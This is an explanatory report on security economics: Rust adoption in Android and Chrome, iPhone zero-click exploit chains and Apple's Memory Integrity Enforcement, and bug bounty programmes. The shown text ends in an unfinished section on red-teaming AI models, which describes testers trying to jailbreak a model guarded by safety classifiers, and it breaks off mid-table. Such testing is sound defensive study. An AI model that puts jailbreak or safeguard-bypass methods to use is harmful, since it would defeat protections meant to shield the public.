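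Rust code can do the same job without the sandbox. Android's developers wrote the software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio, in Rust. This let them run it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory.

Unlike Android's plan for Rust, Chrome's includes replacing some old code. Its developers start with components that have had many bugs and that read complicated data from outside, such as images and fonts. By November 2025 they had replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Google is also building tools to let Rust code use Chrome's existing functions, because it doesn't expect developers to accept a new language that slows them down.

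### Costs and timing

Google hasn't published the full cost of moving to Rust, which includes training, new tools and work to connect Rust with existing code. Its $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation in 2024 is only a small part of that cost. There is no total for bug hunting either. Google paid outside researchers over $17 million in 2025 (Google, 2026), but that covered all its products and every type of flaw, and it excludes the wages of the people who checked the reports and fixed the flaws.

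Rust may offset some of its cost by making developers more productive. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes to Android need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Developers also undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the developers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But C++ changes are more likely to affect old, tangled code, and developers who choose Rust may be unusually careful, so the language probably accounts for only part of the difference.

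Bug hunting takes time and money for as long as the code is in use. Google says teams need constant pressure to fuzz their code and fix what they find. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* adds that flaws in chip makers' low-level code are particularly expensive to fix and test, because each company customises that code. AI hasn't eliminated this work. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that AI scanners consistently raised more false alarms in projects that use memory-unsafe languages.

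As in the earlier comparison of searching with prevention, the advantage of bug hunting is speed. Return to the product with 250 memory flaws, and suppose that the vendor runs an AI search at the start of the first year that removes half of them. The table shows how many are left at the end of each year if the vendor does only this, only switches languages, or does both:

| Year | AI search only | New language only | Both |
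|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 230 | 155 |
| 2 | 205 | 198 | 153 |
| 3 | 223 | 159 | 132 |
| 4 | 234 | 115 | 99 |
| 6 | 244 | 42 | 36 |

The search helps most in the first year, when the new language has hardly made a difference. By the end of the second year, the language has reduced flaws slightly more than the search has. By the sixth, the benefit of the search has almost vanished because developers have kept adding flaws. If the vendor repeated the search every year and removed half of the flaws each time, the number of flaws would settle at about 143. The new language alone brings the number below that in the fourth year.

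In this model, if AI checks on new code stopped 80% of new memory flaws, they would help as much as a language that prevented 80% of them. Google hasn't said what share its checks on Chrome stop. Rust probably prevents more than 95%, even with generous allowances for the weaknesses in Android's figures.

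## Why do zero-click iPhone attacks persist despite Apple's hardening?

A zero-click attack takes over a phone without any action by its owner, usually through a message that the phone processes automatically. Apple has repeatedly added protections against these attacks, but spyware companies keep finding ways around them because some governments will pay millions of dollars for a working attack. The protections have probably made attacks much more expensive. Vulnerability counts don't reflect this, since most of the protections are mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit but don't remove them.

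### Why one flaw is rarely enough

A phone has to process a message before its owner sees it, for example by decoding a picture for a preview. If the decoder has a memory error, an attacker may be able to run code on the phone. But that code starts in a confined process that can't read the owner's files or switch on the microphone. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape that process, and often a third to control the kernel, the core of the operating system.

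An exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence. One of the first that researchers caught on an iPhone, in 2016, delivered Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It combined three memory errors, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. It was a one-click attack because the victim had to tap a link.

Zero-click chains are harder to build than chains that start from a web page, because a message usually gives the attacker little feedback. A web page can run a program in the victim's browser, which lets the attacker examine the phone's memory and adapt. A failed zero-click attempt may also leave a crash record for researchers to find.

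Needing several flaws also changes how much a fix is worth. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 5% chance of finding each flaw and needed only one. Suppose instead that a phone has four layers and the attacker needs a flaw in each:

| Usable flaws in each layer | Chance of finding one in a given layer | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 72.6% |
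| 10 | 40.1% | 2.6% |

Halving the flaws from 100 to 50 now lowers the attacker's chance by 25 percentage points, compared with 7 points when one flaw was enough. A protection that made 90% of the flaws in just two of the layers unusable would lower the attacker's chance from 98% to 16% without removing any flaws. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a team that can get through one layer is likely to do well against the others.

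### Apple's layers

An attacker who sends a malicious iMessage meets these protections in roughly this order:

| Protection | Introduced | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| BlastDoor | 2020 | Unpacks incoming messages in a separate, tightly confined process, written mostly in Apple's memory-safe language, Swift |
| Sandboxing | 2008 for apps | Limits each app, and many system processes, to the files and functions they need |
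| Pointer authentication | 2018 | Adds a cryptographic signature to certain memory addresses, so that the program stops if an attacker has changed one |
| Kernel protections | In stages | Keep different types of kernel data apart, and guard the map of memory even from an attacker who controls the rest of the kernel |
| Lockdown Mode | 2022 | Turns off features that attackers often use, such as most types of message attachment, for people who choose it |
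| Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) | 2025 | Uses the phone's chip to block many memory errors as they happen |

Lockdown Mode can block a message before anything tries to unpack it, and Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) operates inside many of the processes an attacker has to get through, including the kernel, so neither defense really comes at the end of an attack.

### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

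Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, after five years of work. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes MIE as having three parts.

The first limitation is in the allocator, which decides where in memory to put each piece of data. To exploit a memory error, an attacker typically needs one type of data to end up where the program expects another. Apple's allocators keep different types apart, but only in whole blocks of 16 kilobytes, so they can't protect small pieces of data of the same type from each other.

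The chip attaches a secret tag to each small piece of memory, and a program must present the matching tag to use that piece. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of one piece has the wrong tag for the next. When the allocator reuses memory, it changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer works. If the tags don't match, the chip blocks the access and the system can shut the program down.

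The last part keeps the tags secret. A tag has only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16, but a wrong guess usually crashes the program, so attackers would rather learn the tag. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start that work early, and the timing of the work can reveal secrets. Researchers had used this to get past memory tags on Google's Pixel phones. Apple designed its chip so that tags don't affect this timing. It also limited another type of leak, because blocking it completely would have hurt performance too much.

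Arm, which designs the instruction set that Apple's chips use, published memory tagging in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. In one of its modes, the chip reports an error slightly late, which gives an attacker time to act. Apple's chips check every access immediately. This takes up chip space and memory and slows the device, so Apple uses tags only where its memory allocators can't provide the protection themselves.

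### Apple's tests against old attacks

Apple's own attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. Apple says this let it close off whole methods of attack before release. The team also tried to rebuild real exploit chains to work against MIE, and Apple published results for six. MIE blocked each of those six at one or more steps, and the team couldn't repair any of them by substituting new flaws.

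That last result matters most because, according to Apple, memory errors are usually interchangeable. When Apple fixes one, an attacker can often use another in its place. But if MIE blocks the attack step that uses the error, the attacker has to start again with a different method.

Still, these were Apple's tests of its own product, and the attackers who built the old chains had no reason to prepare for MIE. Apple tried to correct for this by also testing the recent flaws it thought were most likely to survive. A few memory errors still had some effect, such as a write that stays within one piece of memory and so never reaches memory with a different tag, but Apple considered them too unreliable for a successful attack.

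Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is also limited by design. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes, but not every program on the phone. Like memory-safe languages, it doesn't prevent logic errors.

### The record of attacks

These are the main known attacks since 2020:

| Disclosed | Attack | Zero-click? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | KISMET | Yes | Message handling, before BlastDoor |
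| September 2021 | FORCEDENTRY | Yes | Image decoding outside BlastDoor, then the sandbox |
| June 2023 | Operation Triangulation | Yes | Font handling, pointer authentication and kernel protections |
| September 2023 | BLASTPASS | Yes | Image decoding and the handling of Wallet attachments |
| June 2025 | Graphite | Yes | Handling of shared photos and videos |
| August 2025 | Attack through WhatsApp | Yes | WhatsApp's checks on messages between linked devices, then Apple's image decoding |
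| February 2026 | CVE-2026-20700 | Not known | The component that loads programs |
| March 2026 | DarkSword | No, the victim had to open a web page | The browser and later layers |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-86950 | Not known | The system's graphics code |

BlastDoor seems to have stopped KISMET, which NSO's customers had used against journalists at Al Jazeera. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, believed the attack didn't work on iOS 14, the first version with BlastDoor. But by February 2021, five months after iOS 14 came out, NSO's customers were using another attack, FORCEDENTRY. It worked because Apple was still decoding some images outside BlastDoor.

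The security company Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation on its own employees' iPhones. The attackers used four zero-days and bypassed one of the strongest kernel protections with the help of a publicly undocumented hardware feature. Because part of the attack relied on hardware, even a complete review of the iPhone's software by Apple's testers could have missed that part.

The best evidence for Lockdown Mode is that it would have blocked the BLASTPASS attack, according to both Apple and Citizen Lab. Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon, shows the risk of relying on memory protections. Citizen Lab confirmed it on the phones of two journalists in Europe. Apple described the flaw used to install it as a logic error, so Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) would probably not have stopped the first step of the attack.

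The 2026 case, CVE-2026-20700, was a flaw in dyld, a component that connects an app's code with the shared libraries it needs. Some press reports dated the flaw to the first iPhone, in 2007, although Apple's advisory gave no age. If those reports are right, it survived about 18 years of testing and every new layer of protection.

The attacker had to be able to write to memory before using this flaw, so it can only have been a later step in a chain of exploits. CyberScoop's *Apple discloses first actively exploited zero-day of 2026* (2026) reports that Apple connected it with two flaws in WebKit, the code Safari uses to display web pages. That suggests the attack began with a web page, but Apple did not say how the attack reached its victims.

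### Has anyone beaten MIE?

Researchers have got past MIE in demonstrations, but there is no confirmed public case of spyware doing so on a victim's phone.

*Apple Patches iOS Zero Day CVE-2026-20700* (Fisher, 2026) quotes Apple's advisory, which says that attackers may have exploited the flaw on versions before iOS 26. Every iPhone with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) shipped with iOS 26 or later, so none of the known victims had one. This indirect evidence that MIE works is weak, because phones with MIE were new and most targets would still have had older ones.

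The second case is less clear because the victims' phones may or may not have had MIE. In September 2026 Apple fixed CVE-2026-86950, an out-of-bounds write in CoreGraphics, the graphics framework that FORCEDENTRY attacked five years earlier. Apple's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026), mentions an attack on versions before iOS 27. Those versions include iOS 26, which runs on phones with and without MIE.

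In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, described the first publicly demonstrated attack to get past MIE, which targeted the macOS kernel. Its researchers found the flaws on April 25, with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and had a working attack by May 1. They started with an ordinary user's access to the Mac, so the attack skipped the early steps that a zero-click attack would need. Calif wrote that the model found the flaws quickly because they were of known types, but that getting past MIE still took human experts.

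By October the company had moved on to iPhones. At a conference in Paris it showed a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on a phone's software, on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. The jailbreak survived a restart, the first to do so on current Apple hardware since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). It also got past MIE, and Apple then countered it with an update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*.

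In November Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode turned on. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, explains that the victim had to accept a doctored PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. The attack was therefore not zero-click, and it would have been hard for a stranger to carry out because AirDrop accepts files only from contacts by default. It began on a version before iOS 27.2 and remained on the phone after an update to 27.2, but it's unclear whether it would work on a phone already running that version.

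The phone opened the PDF in Apple's Preview app. Stefan Esser, a member of the team, says MIE protects Preview only when Lockdown Mode is on. Calif got past it anyway. But if he is right, anyone who leaves Lockdown Mode off has no MIE protection in that app, and an attacker needs only one weakly protected program to get started.

Calif wrote that "MIE was never meant to be hacker-proof", and the demonstrations show that skilled people can defeat it with the right flaws. They don't show how many spyware companies could build a complete zero-click chain, or what it would cost them.

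### How an expensive chain becomes cheap

DarkSword shows what can happen to a costly attack after its first use. In March 2026, Google and the security companies iVerify and Lookout reported finding it on two Ukrainian websites, a news outlet's and a court's. It infected iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2 as soon as the victim opened the page, without the victim having to tap anything on it.

Whoever installed DarkSword left the code on the sites with explanatory notes. Anyone who found it could easily copy it to another server, according to TechRepublic's *Apple's 2026 Security Events* (2026). Researchers also found traces of DarkSword in attacks in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia. They estimated that 221 to 270 million iPhones were still running vulnerable software. Apple eventually released fixes for people who had stayed on iOS 18, which it rarely does once a newer version is available.

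When Apple announced MIE, it said that the only system-level attacks it had seen on iPhones came from mercenary spyware aimed at very few people. That is less reassuring after DarkSword, because the first buyer of an exploit chain may pay millions, but later users can get it almost free and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. In November 2026 the security company Sekoia described another campaign that infected phones through websites. It used only flaws that vendors had already fixed, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026).

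Calif writes that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts DarkSword, so a phone with MIE would have had some protection even without the latest update.

### More fixes, but fewer known attacks

Apple's updates now fix far more vulnerabilities than they did at the start of 2026. The figures for February and May come from CyberScoop and TechRepublic, September's from Ofonagoro (2026), in *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues*, and October's from Gonzales (2026), in *Apple Fixes 163 iPhone, iPad Flaws in iOS 27.2 Update*:

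| Update | Month in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.3 | February | 38 |
| iOS 26.5 | May | more than 60 |
| iOS 27 | September | 126 |
| iOS 27.2 | October | 163 |

Much of this roughly fourfold rise probably comes from more people searching with better tools, as at Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) credits two of the kernel flaws to about 20 people each.

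When 20 people find the same flaw, that can itself raise an attacker's costs, because anyone secretly relying on the flaw loses it, and an exploit chain that needs frequent repairs costs more to maintain. But most flaws like these two, which Apple says could let an app crash the phone, will never be part of an exploit chain.

The number of Apple zero-days that attackers are known to have exploited has fallen. By most press counts, Apple fixed 20 in 2023. CVE-2026-86950, fixed in late September, was only the second in 2026, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Stronger protections could explain the fall, but attackers may also have become better at hiding, or have found that old flaws were good enough.

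### What does an attack cost?

The price of an exploit chain should be a better measure of hardening than the number of flaws, because it reflects the work needed to get through every layer. Some companies that buy exploits and resell them to governments publish the most they will pay:

| Year | Buyer | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million for an attack on iOS 9 |
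| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million for an attack on an iPhone |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million for an attack on any smartphone by text message |

Between 2019 and 2024, the top advertised price for an iPhone exploit chain rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, or 20% to 28% a year. US consumer prices rose by about 23% over the whole period, so inflation explains little of the increase.

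Apple has also raised its own top standard bounty, from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019. In October 2025 it doubled the top award to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to mercenary spyware, with bonuses that can bring the total above $5 million. These increases show what Apple thinks it has to pay, but it might have raised its bounties to attract researchers even if attacks had not become harder.

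The brokers' prices are imperfect evidence too, because they are advertised maximums from companies that benefit from publicity, and nobody knows how many sales take place at those prices. The prices also depend on supply. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several types of iPhone exploit for a few months because too many people were offering them.

Demand matters as well. We would expect the price of exploit chains to rise both if hardening makes them harder to build and if more governments want spyware, but the number of attacks would fall in the first case and rise in the second. Nobody has a reliable enough count of attacks to tell these apart, though most likely chains have become harder to build and demand has grown.

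Even an accurate price for a chain would not be the cost of attacking one person, because the attacker can use the chain many times. Ignoring the smaller expenses of each attack,

cost per person = F/n

where F is the cost of the chain and n is the number of people attacked before it stops working. A $5 million chain used on 100 people costs $50,000 for each of them. If hardening doubles the cost of the chain, and quicker detection halves the number of people attacked, the cost per person rises fourfold to $200,000. Detection and fast updates therefore count for as much in this formula as making the chain harder to build.

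Some real attacks have been much cheaper per person. In 2019 NSO's spyware reached about 1,400 people in about two weeks through a flaw in WhatsApp. If that attack had cost $2 million to develop, it would have cost about $1,400 per person. Governments pay far more because the price also covers software, support and the seller's profit. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, or $115,000 per phone.

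AI may now be reducing the work needed to build a chain. Calif took six days to go from finding flaws to a working attack on a Mac with MIE. Rechsteiner reports that the team said in a talk that an unreleased OpenAI model can help produce zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. If spyware companies can do the same, prices advertised in 2024 or 2025 will be higher than what an attack costs now, even though Apple has since added its strongest protection.

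### Is a small number of attacks a success?

Apple argues that almost no iPhone owner will ever face this kind of attack. More than a billion people use iPhones, so even if spyware infected 10,000 of them a year, the average owner's annual risk would be under 1 in 100,000. SecurityWeek's *Apple Unveils iPhone Memory Protections to Combat Sophisticated Attacks* quotes Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, as saying that Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) aims to make exploit chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". By that standard, MIE can succeed even if governments with large budgets still carry out a few attacks a year.

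The average is a poor guide to the risk for people those governments target. Spyware companies say they sell only to government agencies for national security, but SecurityWeek notes that many of their products reach authoritarian governments, which use them against journalists, activists and dissidents. If 5,000 of the 10,000 infections were among 50,000 such people, their risk would be 1 in 10. An infected phone can also expose anyone who has confided in its owner, such as a reporter's sources.

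Making attacks more expensive protects the most valuable targets last. If the price rises from $50,000 to $200,000 per person, a government would no longer pay to attack someone whose messages are worth $100,000 to it, but it would still pay to attack a journalist whose messages are worth $1 million.

Lockdown Mode is Apple's main protection for people in this position. In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with the mode turned on. Esser dismissed such statements as mostly marketing, arguing that the mode can't truly prevent attacks, only disable features, tighten protections and turn some zero-click attacks into one-click attacks. That last change is still valuable, because the victim can refuse to click. Apple's statement also covers only the attacks it knows about, and it is least likely to know about attacks that use the best spyware.

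## What do outside bug hunters find that internal teams miss?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. It attracts people who search differently from a vendor's own staff and find vulnerabilities that the staff miss. In the early 2010s, bounty reports accounted for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that Google and Mozilla fixed in their browsers. AI has since let both companies find far more flaws themselves, and in 2026 they changed their bounty programmes to avoid paying for flaws that their own tools would soon have found.

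### How a bounty works

The vendor decides which flaws qualify for a reward. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* covers test and released versions of Firefox and normally pays only for flaws that Mozilla rates high or critical. The top reward is $20,000, for taking control of the privileged main process. Mozilla pays up to $10,000 for an attack that lets one website run code in any other, and $3,000 for most other serious flaws. Since 2020 it has also paid for ways around its mitigations, even when the researcher needs special access to demonstrate them (*Bug Bounty Program Updates*, 2020).

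The hunter must then prove that the flaw exists. Mozilla requires a simple test case that reproduces it, along with crash data or an explanation of the cause, but not a working attack. Staff then check the flaw and rate its severity. In Chrome's programme, a panel sets the reward after developers fix the flaw.

If several people report the same flaw, Google pays only for the first report that lets its staff reproduce the flaw, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Mozilla splits the reward between outsiders who report the same flaw within 48 hours of each other. Neither company normally pays for a flaw its staff already knew about. Mozilla makes an exception, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program*, if work has stalled and the outside report allows staff to fix the flaw.

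These rules put most of the risk on the hunter, who may search for months and find nothing, or find something too late to earn a reward. The vendor pays rewards only for successful searches, but it also has to pay staff to read the reports that turn out to be wrong.

### Do outsiders find different flaws?

Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and each searcher's background makes ten of them easy to find and the other 90 almost impossible to find. One team will find only its ten, however long it searches. Ten searchers with unrelated backgrounds will together find about 65, or 100 × (1 − 0.9^10). But if all ten run the same fuzzer, they will find the same ten flaws, and the vendor will receive ten reports of each.

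In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) sorted 25,358 security reports about Chromium, going back to 2008, and 6,066 about Firefox, going back to 2012. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports.

Outsiders and insiders differed most clearly in which versions of the software they reported flaws in. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned stable versions, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. We would expect this if Google's fuzzers catch many new flaws before release and outsiders mostly examine the versions users already have.

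Insiders and outsiders differed less in the types of flaw they found. In Chromium, insiders most often found out-of-bounds errors, while outsiders most often reported use after free, with out-of-bounds errors a close second. In Firefox, both groups found out-of-bounds errors most often. Insiders found flaws most often in the code that translates JavaScript into machine code, and outsiders in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

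Atefi and colleagues found statistically significant differences on every measure and concluded that outsiders complement internal teams. But with thousands of reports, even small differences would be statistically significant. Their results are consistent with two groups that have different strengths but whose findings overlap a good deal.

Outsiders also don't necessarily find the same flaws as attackers. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. These were most often in XPConnect, the component that links JavaScript to the browser's internal functions, and outsiders seldom reported flaws there. With so few cases this may be chance, but a vendor can't assume that bounty hunters will find whatever attackers would.

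### What the early browser bounties cost

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox programmes. The typical rewards in this table come from SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, and the average follows from the first two rows:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
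|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Typical rewards | $500 or $1,000, with a few as high as $10,000 | $3,000 for every accepted flaw |
| Share of fixed vulnerabilities that came from bounties | 28% | 24% |

The shares cover only vulnerabilities listed in security advisories. If the vendors listed their own finds less fully than outsiders' finds, as Google later did for Chrome, the true shares were lower.

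The Chrome and Firefox bug bounty programmes each cost about as much as one member of a browser security team. SecurityWeek gives daily costs of $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for a developer earning $100,000 a year plus overheads. Dividing each programme's total by three years gives about $530 for Chrome and $520 for Firefox, so the daily figures probably cover different periods. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable versions of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities.

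Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared favourably with hiring full-time researchers. But the rewards are only part of the cost, because staff also have to triage the reports. Salaried researchers also do other useful work, such as designing mitigations. Bounties were cheap partly because hunters did so much unpaid searching. Most people who were rewarded had received only one reward, and hunting bugs for these programmes typically paid less than a full-time job.

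Google paid for 2.6 times as many flaws as Mozilla with almost the same money. Its rewards worked somewhat like a lottery, in which a few large prizes attracted people who mostly won small ones. This design may have been efficient, but the browsers also differed in their code, their popularity and the number of flaws left to find, so the comparison can't show how much the design mattered.

Mozilla's rewards later varied too. From 2017 to 2019 it paid $965,750 for 348 bugs, an average of $2,775, though the most common payment was $4,000 (Mozilla, *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future*, 2020). There is better evidence that the size of the top rewards matters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised rewards by up to 200% in July 2024.

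### Why hunters move on

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for many organisations. Most programmes had a burst of finds in the first weeks. The weekly number then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

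This is slower than the 1/t decline that the logarithmic law predicts for a steady search. New hunters kept joining, and the organisations presumably kept adding flaws as they changed their software. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern at all; Twitter's, for example, received reports at a nearly constant rate.

Maillart and colleagues argue that hunters soon run out of bugs they have the skills to find in one programme. They multiplied the chance that a hunter finds k bugs by the total reward for k bugs. Within one programme, this product falls as k^−0.45, so for ten bugs it is about 35% of its value for one. Across all programmes, it rises as k^0.19, so for ten bugs it is about 55% higher. A hunter therefore does better by moving between programmes than by staying with one.

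The data are weaker evidence about individual hunters than this suggests. The share of hunters who find more than x bugs in one programme falls as about 1/x^1.63, so about a third of those who pass five finds go on to pass ten, and about a third of those who pass ten go on to pass twenty. If each find reduced everyone's chances of making another, a much smaller share should get from ten to twenty. More likely, a few hunters are far more skilled or persistent than the rest.

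A vendor needs many hunters because most find only a few bugs. In Maillart and colleagues' data, a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. However, the data came from reward records, which probably left out hunters who found nothing, and programmes with more flaws may have attracted more hunters.

New programmes also draw hunters away from existing ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. The oldest programmes lost less than younger ones, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. Hunters looking for easy finds may already have left the oldest programmes.

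For this reason, Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new hunters over keeping those who have already done well. They also suggest publicizing major updates and temporarily raising rewards for them, which would recreate some of the excitement of a launch.

### More reports, and more noise

Outsiders reported 41 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026, or 10%. This is well below their share in the early 2010s, but only because Mozilla's own AI searches found so many more bugs. Outsiders alone reported more that month than all sources combined had in a typical month of 2025.

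Many outsiders were using AI too. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google. Triaging one security report used to take from 5 minutes to more than 30. At that rate, a thousand worthless reports would take staff from about 83 hours to more than 500. Google has since automated much of its triage. Its system filters out spam and duplicates, runs the hunter's test case, and passes the flaw to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month.

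False reports are a particular problem because, as Mozilla notes, anyone can easily prompt an AI model to find a "problem" in code, while answering a plausible but wrong report is slow and expensive. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new reports because AI had produced so many, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

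Google responded by shifting its rewards towards types of flaw that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. It pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome's main process, and about $250,000 more if the attack also defeats MiraclePtr. It ended the bonuses for showing that a flaw lets an attacker run code inside the sandboxed process for web pages. Standard Chrome rewards fell significantly, according to SecurityWeek, and Google asked for short reports with proof instead of long explanations, which its own tools can now write.

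Google expected its total rewards for all products to exceed its 2025 record, so it was not trying to spend less overall.

In March, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) made a reproducible test case a condition of payment and ruled out payment for flaws that the company's automated tools also find within seven days. Mozilla said that duplicates had increased and that some researchers had managed to "race" its internal tools. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) connects the changes with the growing volume of AI-assisted reports.

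Mozilla also narrowed its top reward to attacks that take over the main process. It was moving Firefox's graphics code into its own sandboxed process, where memory errors are less dangerous and would no longer count as full escapes. These errors now earn $3,000 instead of up to $20,000.

Another proposal shows how hard these rewards are to set. In June, tomrittervg (2026), a contributor to Mozilla's website, proposed in *Bug Bounty Policy Changes* to halve the rewards for memory errors, because better tools had made them easier to find, and to end a bounty for static code analysis. Another member of the project objected that halving the rewards could discourage people from looking at all. They wanted to keep full rewards for hunters who prove that an attacker could control the error, and to deter vague AI-written reports instead. Mozilla's current reward table has no half rate.

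### When does internal search make outside reports redundant?

An outside report adds little if the vendor was about to find the same flaw. This is most likely when both sides run similar tools on code that has just changed. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explains that hunters are very unlikely to be paid for bugs less than seven days old that they found by fuzzing, because Google's own fuzzers have often found them too.

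Atefi and colleagues recommend encouraging hunters to search development versions more, so that vendors can fix more flaws before release. This is compatible with Google's rule if hunters start after the internal tools have run. Google pays for flaws in its Beta and Dev versions, but discourages people from searching code that developers are still changing every day.

Outside bug hunters remain useful when their skills or tools differ from the internal team's, as OpenAI's late discoveries in Firefox suggest. They can also find flaws hidden by the designers' shared assumptions, such as which parts of a program can safely trust each other. More hours of the same internal search might not reveal these flaws.

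A vendor can estimate how much its own search misses by counting the outside reports of flaws it had already found. If outsiders report 50 genuine flaws and the vendor had already found 40 of them, its internal search catches about 80% of the kinds of flaw that outsiders find. That percentage is too high for flaws overall if both groups tend to find the easy ones. Mozilla's April figures can't be used for this calculation because they don't include the number of outside reports that duplicated internal finds.

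The order of the work also matters. Suppose a new product has 100 flaws, and cheap automated checks costing $10,000 would find 60 of them. Outsiders would find 40 of those 60, plus 15 of the 40 that the checks miss. The vendor pays $3,000 for each flaw it didn't already know about:

| | Bounty first, then checks | Checks first, then bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties paid | 55 | 15 |
| Cost of bounties | $165,000 | $45,000 |
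| Cost of checks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $175,000 | $55,000 |
| Flaws found | 75 | 75 |

If the vendor launches the bounty before running its own checks, it pays an extra $120,000 for 40 flaws those checks would have found and has more reports to triage.

The saving could be smaller in practice, because hunters may leave once the easy finds are gone. If the vendor had to double its rewards to keep them, running the checks first would still be much cheaper, at $100,000. But if it kept rewards low and the hunters left, it would miss the 15 flaws that only they would have found. A rule against paying for flaws already found internally also reduces what hunters can expect to earn. If half of a hunter's valid reports are duplicates, a $3,000 reward is worth only $1,500 on average, and the hunter can't know in advance which reports will be rejected.

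A vendor should finish its own checks before opening a bounty only if they are quick as well as cheap. Attackers can search a product for flaws once it is in use, so a vendor that delays its bounty for a year to finish an internal audit may save on rewards but leave its users exposed. Mozilla's seven-day rule avoids this problem because outsiders can report a flaw immediately, and the company can start fixing it while checking whether its own tools would have found it.

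## How much should AI developers spend on red-teaming before release?

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model or system fail in order to learn how it fails. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of it before one major release in 2026, but a popular model's users can soon do far more searching for failures than its testers did. If AI failures resemble software flaws, a developer whose users search 1,000 times as much as its testers would need about 33 times as much testing to halve the number of failures found after release. That much testing is worth the cost when a failure could do enormous and permanent harm. For most other failures, better safeguards and faster responses probably achieve more for the money.

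### What testers do before a release

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model help with a request its developer meant it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one task, while universal jailbreaks work for many, which makes them much more useful to an attacker. To look for both kinds, a developer asks testers to get the model to complete a set of harmful tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes this work for a model that is very good at hacking. Anthropic surrounds the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. It chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that when testers failed, the safeguards were the likely reason. The testers included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and two contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. The contractors also tested the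 next version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Testers | Effort | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
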